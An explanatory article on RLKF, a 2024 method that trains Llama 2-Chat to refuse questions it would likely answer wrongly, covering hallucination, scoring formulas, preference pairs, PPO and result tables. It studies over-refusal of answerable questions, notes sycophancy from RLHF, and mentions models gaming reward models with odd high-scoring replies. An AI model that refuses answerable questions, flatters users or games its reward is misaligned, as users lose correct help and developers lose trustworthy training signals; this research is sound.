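# RLKF: training language models to refuse questions beyond their knowledge

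## What makes a language model reliable?

Reinforcement Learning from Knowledge Feedback (RLKF) trains a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to decline questions it would probably get wrong. Hongshen Xu, Kai Yu and colleagues at the X-LANCE Lab of Shanghai Jiao Tong University introduced the method in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, which appeared at the 2024 Conference on Language Modeling. RLKF estimates which questions a given model can answer, then rewards the model for answering those and refusing the rest. A refusal here means a reply such as "I don't know", given because the model may lack the answer. RLKF does not address refusals of dangerous requests. A model's knowledge boundary is the line between the questions it can answer correctly and those it cannot, and it varies from model to model.

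Language models state wrong answers as fluently and confidently as right ones, which is the problem RLKF addresses. Researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

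Hallucination comes partly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the hallucination rate for such arbitrary facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least about a fifth of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) add in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of this work published in *Nature*, that models seldom get country capitals wrong because capitals appear so often in the text. A better model moves the knowledge boundary outward, but they do not expect larger models or web search to eliminate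 hallucination, since some questions, such as one about a birthday that nobody has listed, have no answer to find.

After pretraining, developers commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives replies numerical scores, and then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. This corrects some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions. But raters who look only for helpfulness will usually prefer a reply that attempts the question to one that declines it, and a rater who does not know the answer cannot tell a confident mistake from a correct reply. Xu and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons tended to score answers above refusals. They also suspect that because RLHF compares replies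 generated by the model itself, a model that rarely refuses produces too few well-judged refusals for anyone to prefer. Training on human approval can also make a model more likely to agree with the user, which is known as sycophancy and which *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* lists as a product of RLHF.

### Honesty, truthfulness and calibration

Suppose DeepSeek-V3 had instead answered 3 July on every attempt, with complete confidence. Whether that counts as a failure, and what kind, depends on which virtue we are judging it by.

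Honesty means saying what one believes. A language model's beliefs are roughly what it learned as fact in training, so if it learned 3 July, the reply is honest. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) calls an output a "faithful" hallucination if it matches what the model has learned but is false, and an unfaithful one if the model made it up and it matches nothing the model has learned. The three different birthdays look like unfaithful hallucinations, since the model can hardly have believed all of them.

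Truthfulness, in the ordinary sense, means saying what is so. The reply fails on that count whatever the model believes.

Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy across many answers. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, a calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. A model that is certain of many false dates is badly calibrated, though a single wrong date isn't enough to show this.

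Xu and colleagues call a model reliable if it answers correctly when it can and refuses when it cannot. By that definition, a reliable model would have said "I don't know" instead of confidently answering 3 July. Oddly, if the model does hold the false date as a fact, "I don't know" is the less candid reply.

Some methods detect errors by sampling several answers and checking whether they agree. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) notes that consistent, systematic errors can escape such checks. For example, a model that gives the same wrong birthday three times appears to know the answer. RLKF has the same weakness because it relies partly on agreement between samples.

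A model can be well calibrated and still be unreliable. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that answers every question wrongly and reports 0% confidence each time, so it is perfectly calibrated but always hallucinates. A model that is always right but always reports 0% confidence never hallucinates, yet it has the worst possible calibration error. Calibration still helps a model choose between answering and refusing, because that choice requires a useful estimate of its chance of being right.

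### Why the target is not honesty

Xu and colleagues considered honesty as the goal and gave it up because they could not measure it. In an appendix they treat it as a sorting problem. Let $A$ be the number of questions the model answers, $K$ the number for which it has enough knowledge to answer correctly, and $AK$ the number that fall under both. Two standard measures would then describe how well the model sorts:

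$$\text{precision} = \frac{AK}{A}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{AK}{K}$$

Precision is easy to measure if correct answers count as knowledge, though an occasional one will be a lucky guess. Recall is harder to measure because $K$ includes questions that the model could have answered but refused, and we can't see what it would have said. Xu and colleagues add that each model knows a different share of the questions, so two models are in effect tested on different tasks, and comparing their scores would mean little.

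Yang and colleagues had faced the same difficulty a few months earlier. Following the *Analects* of Confucius, they define honesty as saying that you know when you know and that you don't when you don't. Nobody can look up what a model knows, so they approximate it by counting a question as known if the model answers it correctly or, in some of their training methods, if a large enough share of repeated samples is correct. They then compare the model before and after training. Among the questions that the model used to answer correctly, the over-conservativeness score is the share that it now refuses. Among those that it failed to answer correctly both before and after, the prudence score is the share that it now refuses. The honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness.

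The untrained model's answers can be used to estimate how many questions the trained model refuses but could have answered, a count the RLKF appendix gives up on. The estimate is imperfect, because training can make a model forget some answers and get others right for the first time, and the method does not help with two unrelated models. Running the same model again with a different prompt can also give an estimate. Kalai and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini the 4,326 short factual questions in a test called SimpleQA. Under the ordinary prompt, the model left 63.2% unanswered and got 16.0% right. When the prompt stated that only correct answers earn credit, so that wrong guesses carried no penalty, it left 1.5% unanswered and got 21.8% right. So under the ordinary prompt the model declined roughly 6% of the questions although it could produce the right answer, in some cases no doubt by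 luck. The appendix's objection holds for a single run of a single model, but is weaker when a second run is possible.

In practice, Yang and colleagues also depart from their own definition in the case of the repeated false date. By the definition, a model that believes the date is 3 July and says so is honest. But their scoring counts the question as unknown because the answer is wrong, so the model should refuse. They defend this by hypothesizing that wrong answers to general knowledge questions come more often from fabrication than from false belief, and they set deliberate lying aside. If we accept this, an honest model in their working sense behaves almost identically to a reliable model in Xu and colleagues' sense, and the two papers disagree mostly about scoring.

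### Scoring answers, refusals and errors

Xu and colleagues rank a correct answer above a refusal, and a refusal above a wrong answer. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models contain the same ranking, Kalai and colleagues point out, and attach no numbers to it. The RLKF paper does attach numbers. Take $N$ questions, of which the model answers $C$ correctly and $W$ wrongly and refuses $R$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{C}{C+W}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{C}{N}, \qquad \text{truthfulness} = \frac{C+R}{N} = 1 - \frac{W}{N}$$

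Precision is the share of given answers that are correct. Accuracy counts refusals in the total, so every refusal holds it down. Truthfulness is now a technical term, the share of questions on which the model avoids an error, and a model that refuses everything gets full marks for it. Because accuracy alone favours guessing and truthfulness alone favours silence, Xu and colleagues combine them in a weighted average, the reliability score:

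$$\text{reliability} = \alpha \cdot \text{truthfulness} + (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{accuracy}$$

The weight $\alpha$ is called error sensitivity, and a higher value penalizes errors more relative to refusals. Truthfulness exceeds accuracy by the share of refusals, so the score equals $(C + \alpha R)/N$. With $\alpha$ fixed, a correct answer earns 1, a refusal earns $\alpha$ and an error earns 0. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is $p$ for answering and $\alpha$ for refusing, so answering is better only when $p$ is greater than $\alpha$. For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.75, a model with a two-in-three chance of being right does better on average by refusing. At $\alpha = 0$ the score is plain accuracy, and refusing never improves it.

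Most tests of language models have no penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade each answer as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, offers partial credit, but its grading scale may still place an admission of ignorance below a passable reply that contains hallucinations. They compare the model to a student who would be foolish to leave a blank in an exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers. Because developers choose and tune models by these scores, they end up favoring models that guess.

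SimpleQA results show how much accuracy alone can distort a comparison. Kalai and colleagues ran both GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI model, on the benchmark. o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and left 2.6% unanswered. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly. o4-mini is more accurate, but GPT-5-mini scores higher on the RLKF measures of truthfulness (79.2% against 23.2%) and precision (about 43% against 21%). With a fixed weight $\alpha$, GPT-5-mini has the higher reliability score for any $\alpha$ above roughly 0.08, so o4-mini is preferable only if errors count for almost nothing.

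Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for mistakes in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is the confidence the examiner wants before the model answers. The penalty is therefore 1 point for $t = 0.5$, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. Answering has a higher expected score than refusing only if the chance of being right exceeds $t$. This is the fixed-weight RLKF score on another scale. Subtracting $\alpha$ from each of 1, $\alpha$ and 0, then dividing by $1-\alpha$, gives the same marks with $t$ in place of $\alpha$. Terven and colleagues use a third scale with the same threshold, and they add a caution that applies to all three: the rule supplies an incentive but does not ensure that the model can estimate its chance of success accurately.

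### The default weight

By default, Xu and colleagues set $\alpha$ equal to the answer rate, the share of all questions that the model answers instead of refusing. They do this to discourage both blanket refusal and blanket answering. If a model refuses every question, $\alpha$ is 0 and only its accuracy counts, which is also 0. For a model that answers every question, $\alpha$ is 1 and only truthfulness counts, which is no higher than accuracy when there are no refusals.

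Both extremes do score badly. In between, the default weight has a side effect. The following derivation and example are this text's own and do not come from the RLKF paper. Write $a$ for the answer rate. Truthfulness minus accuracy is the share of refusals, $1-a$, so

$$\text{reliability} = \text{accuracy} + a\,(\text{truthfulness} - \text{accuracy}) = \text{accuracy} + a(1-a)$$

The term $a(1-a)$ is a bonus that depends on how often the model answers, not on whether the answers are right. It is zero when the model answers none or all of the questions, and it peaks at 0.25 when the model answers half of them.

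If a model knows the answers to 20 of 100 questions, the ideal behaviour is to answer those 20 and refuse the other 80, which scores $0.20 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.36$. If the model also answers 30 of the other 80 and gets them all wrong, its accuracy stays at 0.20, but its answer rate rises to 0.5 and its score rises to $0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.45$.

| Behaviour on 100 questions, 20 known | Accuracy | Truthfulness | Default score | Score with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.5 |
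|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses all 100 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Answers the 20, refuses 80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Answers the 20, gets 30 more wrong, refuses 50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Answers the 20, gets 80 more wrong | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The fixed weight correctly gives the ideal behaviour the highest score. But it also gives half the maximum score to a model that refuses every question, which is the behaviour Xu and colleagues wanted to rule out.

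The side effect depends on $a$, the share of questions the model answers. On a large set of questions, one more answer, with chance $p$ of being right, raises the default score when $p$ is greater than $2a - 1$. This threshold is 0.5 for a model that answers three quarters of the questions and 0.8 for one that answers nine tenths, so a model that answers nearly everything has good reason to refuse when it is unsure. If the model answers fewer than half the questions, the threshold is negative, and even an answer that is sure to be wrong raises the score. A model that knows 80 of the 100 questions therefore scores higher if it refuses the other 20 (0.96) than if it gets them wrong (0.80).

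The default score thus favors an error over a refusal only when a model answers fewer than half of the questions. The RLKF-trained model answers about 44% in the paper's main arithmetic test, but this is so close to 50% that extra wrong answers could have added less than half a point out of 100 to its score. The risk is greater when comparing two methods with very different answer rates, because part of the gap between their default scores may come from the bonus alone. Comparing accuracy and truthfulness side by side avoids that problem.

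## How does RLKF teach a model to refuse?

RLKF uses the same training method as RLHF, but its comparisons come from measuring what the model can answer instead of from human raters. Xu and colleagues start with Llama 2-Chat 7B, a small open chat model that Meta had already trained with human feedback. They build the comparisons, called preference pairs, from the model's own answers and ready-made refusals. They then train a reward model on these pairs and use it to adjust Llama 2-Chat.

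### Pairs for questions with checkable answers

Most of the training questions are randomly generated sums, 10,000 of them, which a calculator can check. Llama 2-Chat answers each sum several times. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the answers can differ, and the number of correct ones gives a rough idea of whether the sum lies within the model's knowledge boundary. The pairing rule has three cases:

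- If every sample is correct, a correct answer beats a refusal.
- If only some samples are correct, a correct answer beats a wrong one.
- If no sample is correct, a refusal beats a wrong answer.

The table applies the rule to three sums, the hardest of which comes from the RLKF paper. The sample counts are illustrative because Xu and colleagues do not report how many samples they drew.

| Sum | Correct samples out of 10 (illustrative) | Better reply | Worse reply |
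|---|---|---|---|
| 47 + 25 | 10 | 72 | A refusal |
| 46 × 83 | 3 | 3,818 | A wrong number, such as 3,718 |
| 3075 × 8611 | 0 | A refusal | A wrong number, such as 26,378,825 |

ChatGPT, rather than Llama 2-Chat, generated various versions of the refusal, and each pair that needs a refusal gets one of them at random. The published examples politely mention limited computing ability and recommend a calculator.

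The second row shows a gap in the rule. A model that gets a sum right three times in ten will usually mislead the user, yet the pair does not favour refusing, because one correct sample is enough to prevent that. If the model has a 10% chance of being right on each attempt, ten samples include at least one correct answer about 65% of the time, and twenty samples about 88% of the time. Drawing more samples therefore gives a better estimate of what the model knows but leaves fewer pairs that favour refusal.

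### Pairs for questions without checkable answers

Developers have no answer key for many questions. To imitate that situation, Xu and colleagues take 2,000 word problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics questions, and ignore the supplied answers. They instead use self-consistency, which is how often repeated samples give the same answer. They rank an answer above a refusal if more than half of the samples agree, and below it if fewer than half do. With ten samples, exactly five matching answers produce no preference pair.

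This rule favours refusal much more readily than the one for checkable sums. If the model answered 46 × 83 correctly three times and gave seven different wrong numbers, the agreement rule would favour refusing. The rule also never pairs two answers, so the reward model cannot learn from it to tell a right answer from a wrong one. The answer in each pair is picked at random from the samples, so when six out of ten agree, the reward model may be trained to rank one of the other four above a refusal.

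### From pairs to a trained model

The reward model starts as a copy of Llama 2-Chat 7B. It first trains on general helpfulness comparisons, so that it can still judge ordinary replies, and then on the new pairs. For each pair, training reduces the ranking loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y^+) - r_\theta(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y^+$ the better reply and $y^-$ the worse one. The reward model, with adjustable weights $\theta$, gives reply $y$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The function $\sigma$ converts the gap between two scores into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.13 if the better reply scores 2 points higher and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

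The reward model receives only questions and replies, not the sample counts, so it has to learn which kinds of question Llama 2-Chat tends to get wrong. This also allows it to score replies to new questions.

In the last step, Llama 2-Chat practises on 3,000 further sums and 1,000 word problems. The aim is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

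$\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, $D$ is the set of practice questions, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the original. $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives reply $y$ to question $x$. The second term penalises drift from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_0(y\mid x)$ over the trained model's replies. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and large if the trained model often gives replies that the original would hardly ever give. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and Xu and colleagues do not state its value.

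According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF systems still use such a penalty in 2026. Without enough restraint, a model can learn to give odd replies that the reward model scores highly, such as repeated text or readable reasoning that ends in an absurd answer. In RLKF, the penalty should also make the model less likely to start giving the same stock refusal to every question.

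The algorithm that carries out this step is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which dates from 2017. The model generates a reply, the reward model scores it, and PPO compares the result with the score it expected. The difference is called the advantage, $A$. If $A$ is positive, PPO makes the words of that reply more likely, and if $A$ is negative, less likely. To avoid lurching after a few lucky replies, PPO maximizes a clipped quantity:

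$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)\big]$$

The ratio $\rho$ is a word's new probability divided by its probability when the model generated the reply, and the clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. *PPO Clipped Surrogate Objective*, an interactive demonstration from Oakland University, starts with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. At that value, PPO stops raising a good word's probability once the word has become 20% more likely. If a word's probability has moved in the wrong direction, PPO still applies the full correction. Clipping limits how much the model changes in each round of updates, while the KL penalty limits its total drift.

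Suppose the model replies to 3075 × 8611 with a wrong number. If the reward model has learned that such products are beyond Llama 2-Chat, it gives the reply a low score, and PPO makes similar replies less likely. A refusal scores higher and becomes more likely.

The outcome is harder to predict for sums that the model sometimes gets right. Let $r_c$, $r_r$ and $r_w$ be the scores of a correct answer, a refusal and a wrong answer, which should rank in that order. Leaving the KL penalty aside, a model with chance $p$ of being right gains by answering only if

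$$p > \frac{r_r - r_w}{r_c - r_w}$$

If a correct answer scores 2 and a wrong one −2, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure if a refusal scores 1, but more than 25% sure if a refusal scores −1. Both scores rank a refusal between a correct answer and a wrong one. The preference pairs specify only that order, so they don't let the developer choose the threshold, as fixing $\alpha$ in the reliability score or setting a reward for each outcome does. The calculation also assumes that the reward model can recognize a correct product, which is doubtful because it is a copy of the model that cannot compute that product.

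Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, criticize two common features of this kind of training. The first is feedback on text that the current model did not produce. This applies partly to RLKF, because PPO uses replies from the current model but the reward model was trained on ChatGPT's refusals and on answers sampled before training. The second is giving a single verdict to a whole reply that may mix true and false statements, which matters a great deal for a biography but little for an arithmetic problem with one answer.

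### Does agreement show knowledge?

The agreement rule works well when a model's wrong answers vary, but if the model repeats the same wrong answer, the rule favours answering and training reinforces the mistake.

Such errors are common. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 random samples all have the same meaning as that answer. Across nine Llama and Qwen models, larger models made errors that varied between samples much less often, but made self-consistent errors about as often or slightly more often. The researchers also tested semantic entropy, which detects errors by measuring how much sampled answers vary in meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the chance that this method rated a wrong answer as more suspect than a correct one was 0.88 for varying errors and 0.46 for self-consistent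 ones, where guessing would give 0.5.

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) also covers small changes to a question, such as rewording it or reordering its options. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 80%. How consistent the errors are also depends on the subject. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) found mostly consistent errors on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and mostly random ones on the medical test Med-HALT.

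The agreement rule may work less well for models that reason at length before answering. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched reasoning on and off in the same Qwen3 models. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the 8B model on one mathematics test, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51. But reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell by a factor of 2.7.

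Still, agreement carries information about correctness, and measuring it requires no answer key. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a positive correlation between agreement and correctness in all 12 settings, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. The worst case was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions with four options, where answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong 48% of the time. The correlation was higher in every comparison on competition mathematics, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and wrong answers can vary more. Xu and colleagues used GSM8K, which resembles the competition mathematics, so their choice of dataset was relatively favourable to the proxy.

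The RLKF paper's appendix also tests sampling five answers to each question and refusing when agreement is too low. On GSM8K, this method beat the RLKF-trained model on both accuracy (20.1% against 17.0%) and truthfulness (77.1% against 59.6%), though it used ten times as much computation per question. Some of the extra accuracy may come from choosing the most common answer, but the large gap in truthfulness suggests that agreement between the answers held more information than the trained model had learned.

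RLKF also avoids the worst consequence of treating agreement among a model's answers as a sign that they are correct. Some methods reward a model for matching its own majority answer and recompute that majority as training proceeds, which creates a feedback loop. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small Qwen model trained this way on hard competition problems. Its sampled answers came to agree almost completely, while its accuracy fell to zero. RLKF measures agreement before training and rewards the model for answering, whatever the answer is, so the loop cannot start unless someone repeats the whole procedure on the trained model.

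### A second method called RLKF

A separate method of the same name, from January 2024, also uses the model's internal state. As a language model processes a question, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. In *Learning to Trust Your Feelings*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations, to predict before the model starts to answer whether it knows the answer.

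The best probes were over 85% accurate in most setups, across five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Liang and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and scored them for consistency. They labelled a question known if all five answers scored in the top 35%, and unknown if all five scored in the bottom 35%. Leaving out the other questions made the test fairly easy, and including borderline ones would probably have lowered the accuracy.

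Even so, the result implies that a model can carry a signal that it lacks an answer without expressing it in its replies. Liang and colleagues call this self-awareness. More modestly, the probe may only pick up features that go with failure, such as an obscure name in the question. The difference hardly matters for teaching refusal, since the model could use either kind of signal to determine when to refuse.

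Activations may also help with self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues trained probes on a model's activations after it had answered. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the probes' detection score was 0.92 on varying errors and 0.79 on self-consistent ones, where it was still far higher than semantic entropy's. Adding a probe on a second model's activations raised the 0.79 to 0.87.

Liang and colleagues combine the probe with consistency checks, including comparisons with a reference answer, in a labelling tool called DreamCatcher. Its labels matched a human annotator's on 81% of 200 replies. For known questions, a factual answer ranks above uncertainty, and for unknown questions, uncertainty ranks above a hallucination. For mixed questions, where some samples are right and some wrong, the order is factual answer, uncertainty, then hallucination. This fills the gap in Xu and colleagues'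 rule, because even a question that the model only occasionally gets right produces a comparison that favours admitting uncertainty over hallucinating.

DreamCatcher counts a reply as correct if its total score is above the median, so about half of all replies pass regardless of how good the model is. As a result, the share of known questions was between 45% and 52% for all five models. A strong model may therefore learn to express doubt about questions it answers well, and a weak model may learn to answer questions it gets wrong.

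Liang and colleagues also train the model differently. They prompt the model itself for uncertain replies instead of using templates. During PPO, they sometimes supply the first few words of the preferred reply, so that the model practises replies it would rarely start on its own. They also set the KL penalty to zero. This did no visible harm, as average scores on eight knowledge and reasoning tests rose by 0.5 to 3.2 points. TruthfulQA scores rose for four of the five models. But Liang and colleagues did not report how often the trained models refused, so these gains do not show whether the models learned to decline the right questions.

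## How many errors did RLKF remove, and how many correct answers did it cost?

On arithmetic, RLKF removed about 80% of the model's errors and about 12% of its correct answers. The trade-off was worse on word problems and quiz questions. All of these results are from 2024 and from one model, Llama 2-Chat 7B, which was small even then and got little more than a third of the arithmetic problems right before RLKF.

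Xu and colleagues tested the trained model on 1,000 new arithmetic problems involving addition, subtraction, multiplication and division of numbers with up to five digits. They chose the numbers so that short and long ones were equally likely, and worded the questions using hundreds of templates. They took word problems from GSM8K and general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA.

The paper uses "out-of-domain" to mean that training did not use GSM8K's answer key. The term usually means that a model has not trained on that kind of question, but both the reward model and Llama 2-Chat had trained on GSM8K questions. The results therefore don't show whether learning to refuse carries over to an unfamiliar kind of problem.

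The two simplest baselines involve no training and differ only in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's question. One has no system prompt. The other uses the standard Llama 2 prompt, which includes an instruction not to share false information if the model doesn't know the answer. The table gives percentages of all questions.

| Test | Model | Correct (accuracy) | Wrong (error rate) | Refused |
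|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | No system prompt | 36.1 | 59.4 | 4.5 |
| | Cautious prompt | 24.1 | 31.0 | 44.9 |
| | RLKF | 31.9 | 11.9 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K | No system prompt | 24.6 | 73.8 | 1.6 |
| | Cautious prompt | 10.4 | 35.7 | 53.9 |
| | RLKF | 17.0 | 40.4 | 42.6 |
| TriviaQA | No system prompt | 58.9 | 38.8 | 2.3 |
| | Cautious prompt | 42.4 | 36.3 | 21.3 |
| | RLKF | 50.1 | 18.1 | 31.8 |

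A second copy of Llama 2-Chat 7B extracted the final answer from each reply or labelled the reply a refusal. It probably made some mistakes. Xu and colleagues write that the model being tested never refuses without a system prompt, yet 4.5% of its replies to arithmetic questions were labelled refusals, perhaps because the second copy found no answer in them.

### Errors removed per correct answer lost

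Compared with the model that had no system prompt, for each correct answer it lost, RLKF removed about 11 errors on arithmetic, 4 on GSM8K and 2 on TriviaQA. These ratios were calculated for this report. The arithmetic ratio is the least certain because it is based on a loss of only 42 correct answers in 1,000. A loss of 60 would have made it about 8.

The ratios also overstate how well RLKF did on GSM8K. Without a system prompt, the model gave three wrong answers to GSM8K questions for every right one, so refusing at random would remove 3 errors per correct answer lost. Random refusal would remove about 1.6 on arithmetic and 0.7 on TriviaQA. RLKF's ratio was therefore roughly 7 times that of random refusal on arithmetic and 3.6 times on TriviaQA, but only 1.5 times on GSM8K.

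*Towards Reliable Large Audio Language Model* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that makes this correction, the Reliability Gain Index. It is the logarithm of the share of originally wrong answers that a method removes divided by the share of originally correct answers that it removes. Random refusal scores zero. The index tracks each question individually, while the ratios above use totals and so miss questions that changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

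On GSM8K, precision rose only from 25.0% to 29.6%. About 70% of the answers the RLKF-trained model gave were still wrong, so a user who trusted an answer because the model had not refused would usually be mistaken.

The cautious prompt was a poor substitute for RLKF training. On TriviaQA, the prompt removed 16.5 correct answers per 100 questions but only 2.5 errors, which is considerably worse than refusing at random. RLKF gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the prompt on arithmetic and TriviaQA. On GSM8K, RLKF gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones.

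### Which sums does the trained model refuse?

Most of the refusals are on the harder operations. The table compares the RLKF-trained model with GPT-4o, a much stronger OpenAI model from 2024, and gives results as percentages of each kind of arithmetic problem.

| Operation | RLKF correct | RLKF refused | RLKF wrong | GPT-4o correct | GPT-4o wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 72.8 | 4.4 | 22.8 | 99.6 | 0.4 |
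| Subtraction | 28.3 | 57.4 | 14.3 | 93.6 | 3.2 |
| Division | 18.6 | 72.7 | 8.7 | 81.8 | 17.8 |
| Multiplication | 8.4 | 89.9 | 1.7 | 49.8 | 50.2 |

The harder each of the four operations is for GPT-4o, the more often the trained model refuses it. The length of the numbers matters less, with the trained model refusing 48% of sums with one- or two-digit numbers and 62% of those with three to five digits.

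A model that had simply learned to answer additions and refuse multiplications would produce a similar pattern, but the trained model can't be going by the operation alone. The simpler model would make most of its mistakes on addition. The trained model makes nearly half of its remaining errors there, because it attempts almost every addition and gets about a quarter of them wrong. But it also answers about one multiplication in ten and gets 83% of those right, so it must be picking out some of the easy ones.

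Tests of the reward model help explain why RLKF was more selective on arithmetic than on word problems. Xu and colleagues built preference pairs from test questions, this time using answer keys for GSM8K too, and counted how often the reward model gave the better reply the higher score. Guessing would score 50%. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons scored 58.6% on arithmetic and 51.6% on GSM8K. Adding RLKF's preference pairs to the training data raised those scores to 84.3% and 67.1%.

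The reward model's gain on GSM8K came with a greater tendency to favor unnecessary refusals. On problems that Llama 2-Chat could not solve, the reward model preferred a refusal to a wrong answer 64.9% of the time, up from 27.3%. But on problems that Llama 2-Chat could solve, the reward model preferred the correct answer to a refusal 70.6% of the time, down from 95.0%.

Both kinds of training pair contributed. Training on pairs from the sums alone gave 57.9% on GSM8K, and training only on pairs based on agreement between samples gave 53.4%, barely better than guessing. The agreement pairs seem to have been too noisy to teach refusal by themselves, but they helped when the reward model was also trained on pairs with checked answers.

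For sums that Llama 2-Chat sometimes gets right, the reward model preferred the correct answer to a wrong one 76.4% of the time, up from 55.5%. That may be surprising, since the reward model is a copy of a model that often can't do the sum. But some wrong answers may be easy to spot without a full calculation, for example because the last digit is impossible.

RLKF did little damage to the model's general knowledge. The model's average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to physics, fell from 46.5 to 46.2, and its score on science and mathematics fell from 37.5 to 36.6. The reward model also kept much of its ability to judge ordinary helpfulness. It scored 3 to 10 points below UltraRM, a larger reward model, on three public collections of human preferences. Xu and colleagues copied UltraRM's training procedure for the helpfulness stage.

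### Comparison with other training methods

The fairest comparison is with ordinary RLHF, because Xu and colleagues used the same practice questions for both and changed only the reward model. On GSM8K, accuracy was almost the same (17.0% for RLKF and 17.4% for RLHF), but the error rate was 40.4% for RLKF and 57.1% for RLHF. On arithmetic, RLKF got 31.9% of questions right, compared with 27.4% for RLHF, and 11.9% wrong, compared with 40.9%. The new preference pairs, not just extra practice, must account for most of these differences.

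Xu and colleagues also tried a three-valued reward, which skips the reward model and gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for an error. On arithmetic, the model trained this way got 27.6% of sums right and 32.4% wrong, well behind RLKF. It is surprising that a reward based directly on the outcome did so much worse than a learned approximation of it. Xu and colleagues say they did little tuning of the reinforcement learning stage, which may have affected some methods more than others. On GSM8K, the model trained with the three-valued reward matched RLKF's error rate with half as many correct answers, but it had been trained only on sums.

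Showing the model examples removed fewer errors than RLKF did. With five correctly answered sums and five refusals in the prompt, Llama 2-Chat still got 54.6% of the arithmetic test wrong.

The strongest alternative to RLKF was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good replies directly, here the preferred replies to the 10,000 training sums. Fine-tuning raised arithmetic accuracy to 52.4%, from 36.1% for the original model without a system prompt, so it seems to have improved the model's arithmetic as well as its refusals. Its reliability score, at the paper's default weight, was 61.2, compared with 56.5 for RLKF. But it refused only about 10% of the sums and got 37.8% wrong, three times the error rate of RLKF.

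On GSM8K, by contrast, the fine-tuned model refused about 80% of the problems and answered 4.7% correctly. Xu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the model learns its training sums too narrowly. That may well be right, but the comparison was uneven because the fine-tuned model was trained only on sums, while RLKF used GSM8K questions in training.

When RLKF was applied after fine-tuning, the model answered 33.1% of arithmetic questions correctly and 11.8% incorrectly, almost the same as with RLKF alone. RLKF removed most of the accuracy that fine-tuning had added. It eliminated only about 1.3 errors for each correct answer lost from the fine-tuned model, compared with 11 from the original model. The paper gives no GSM8K result for the combination.

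### How far does the verdict depend on the score?

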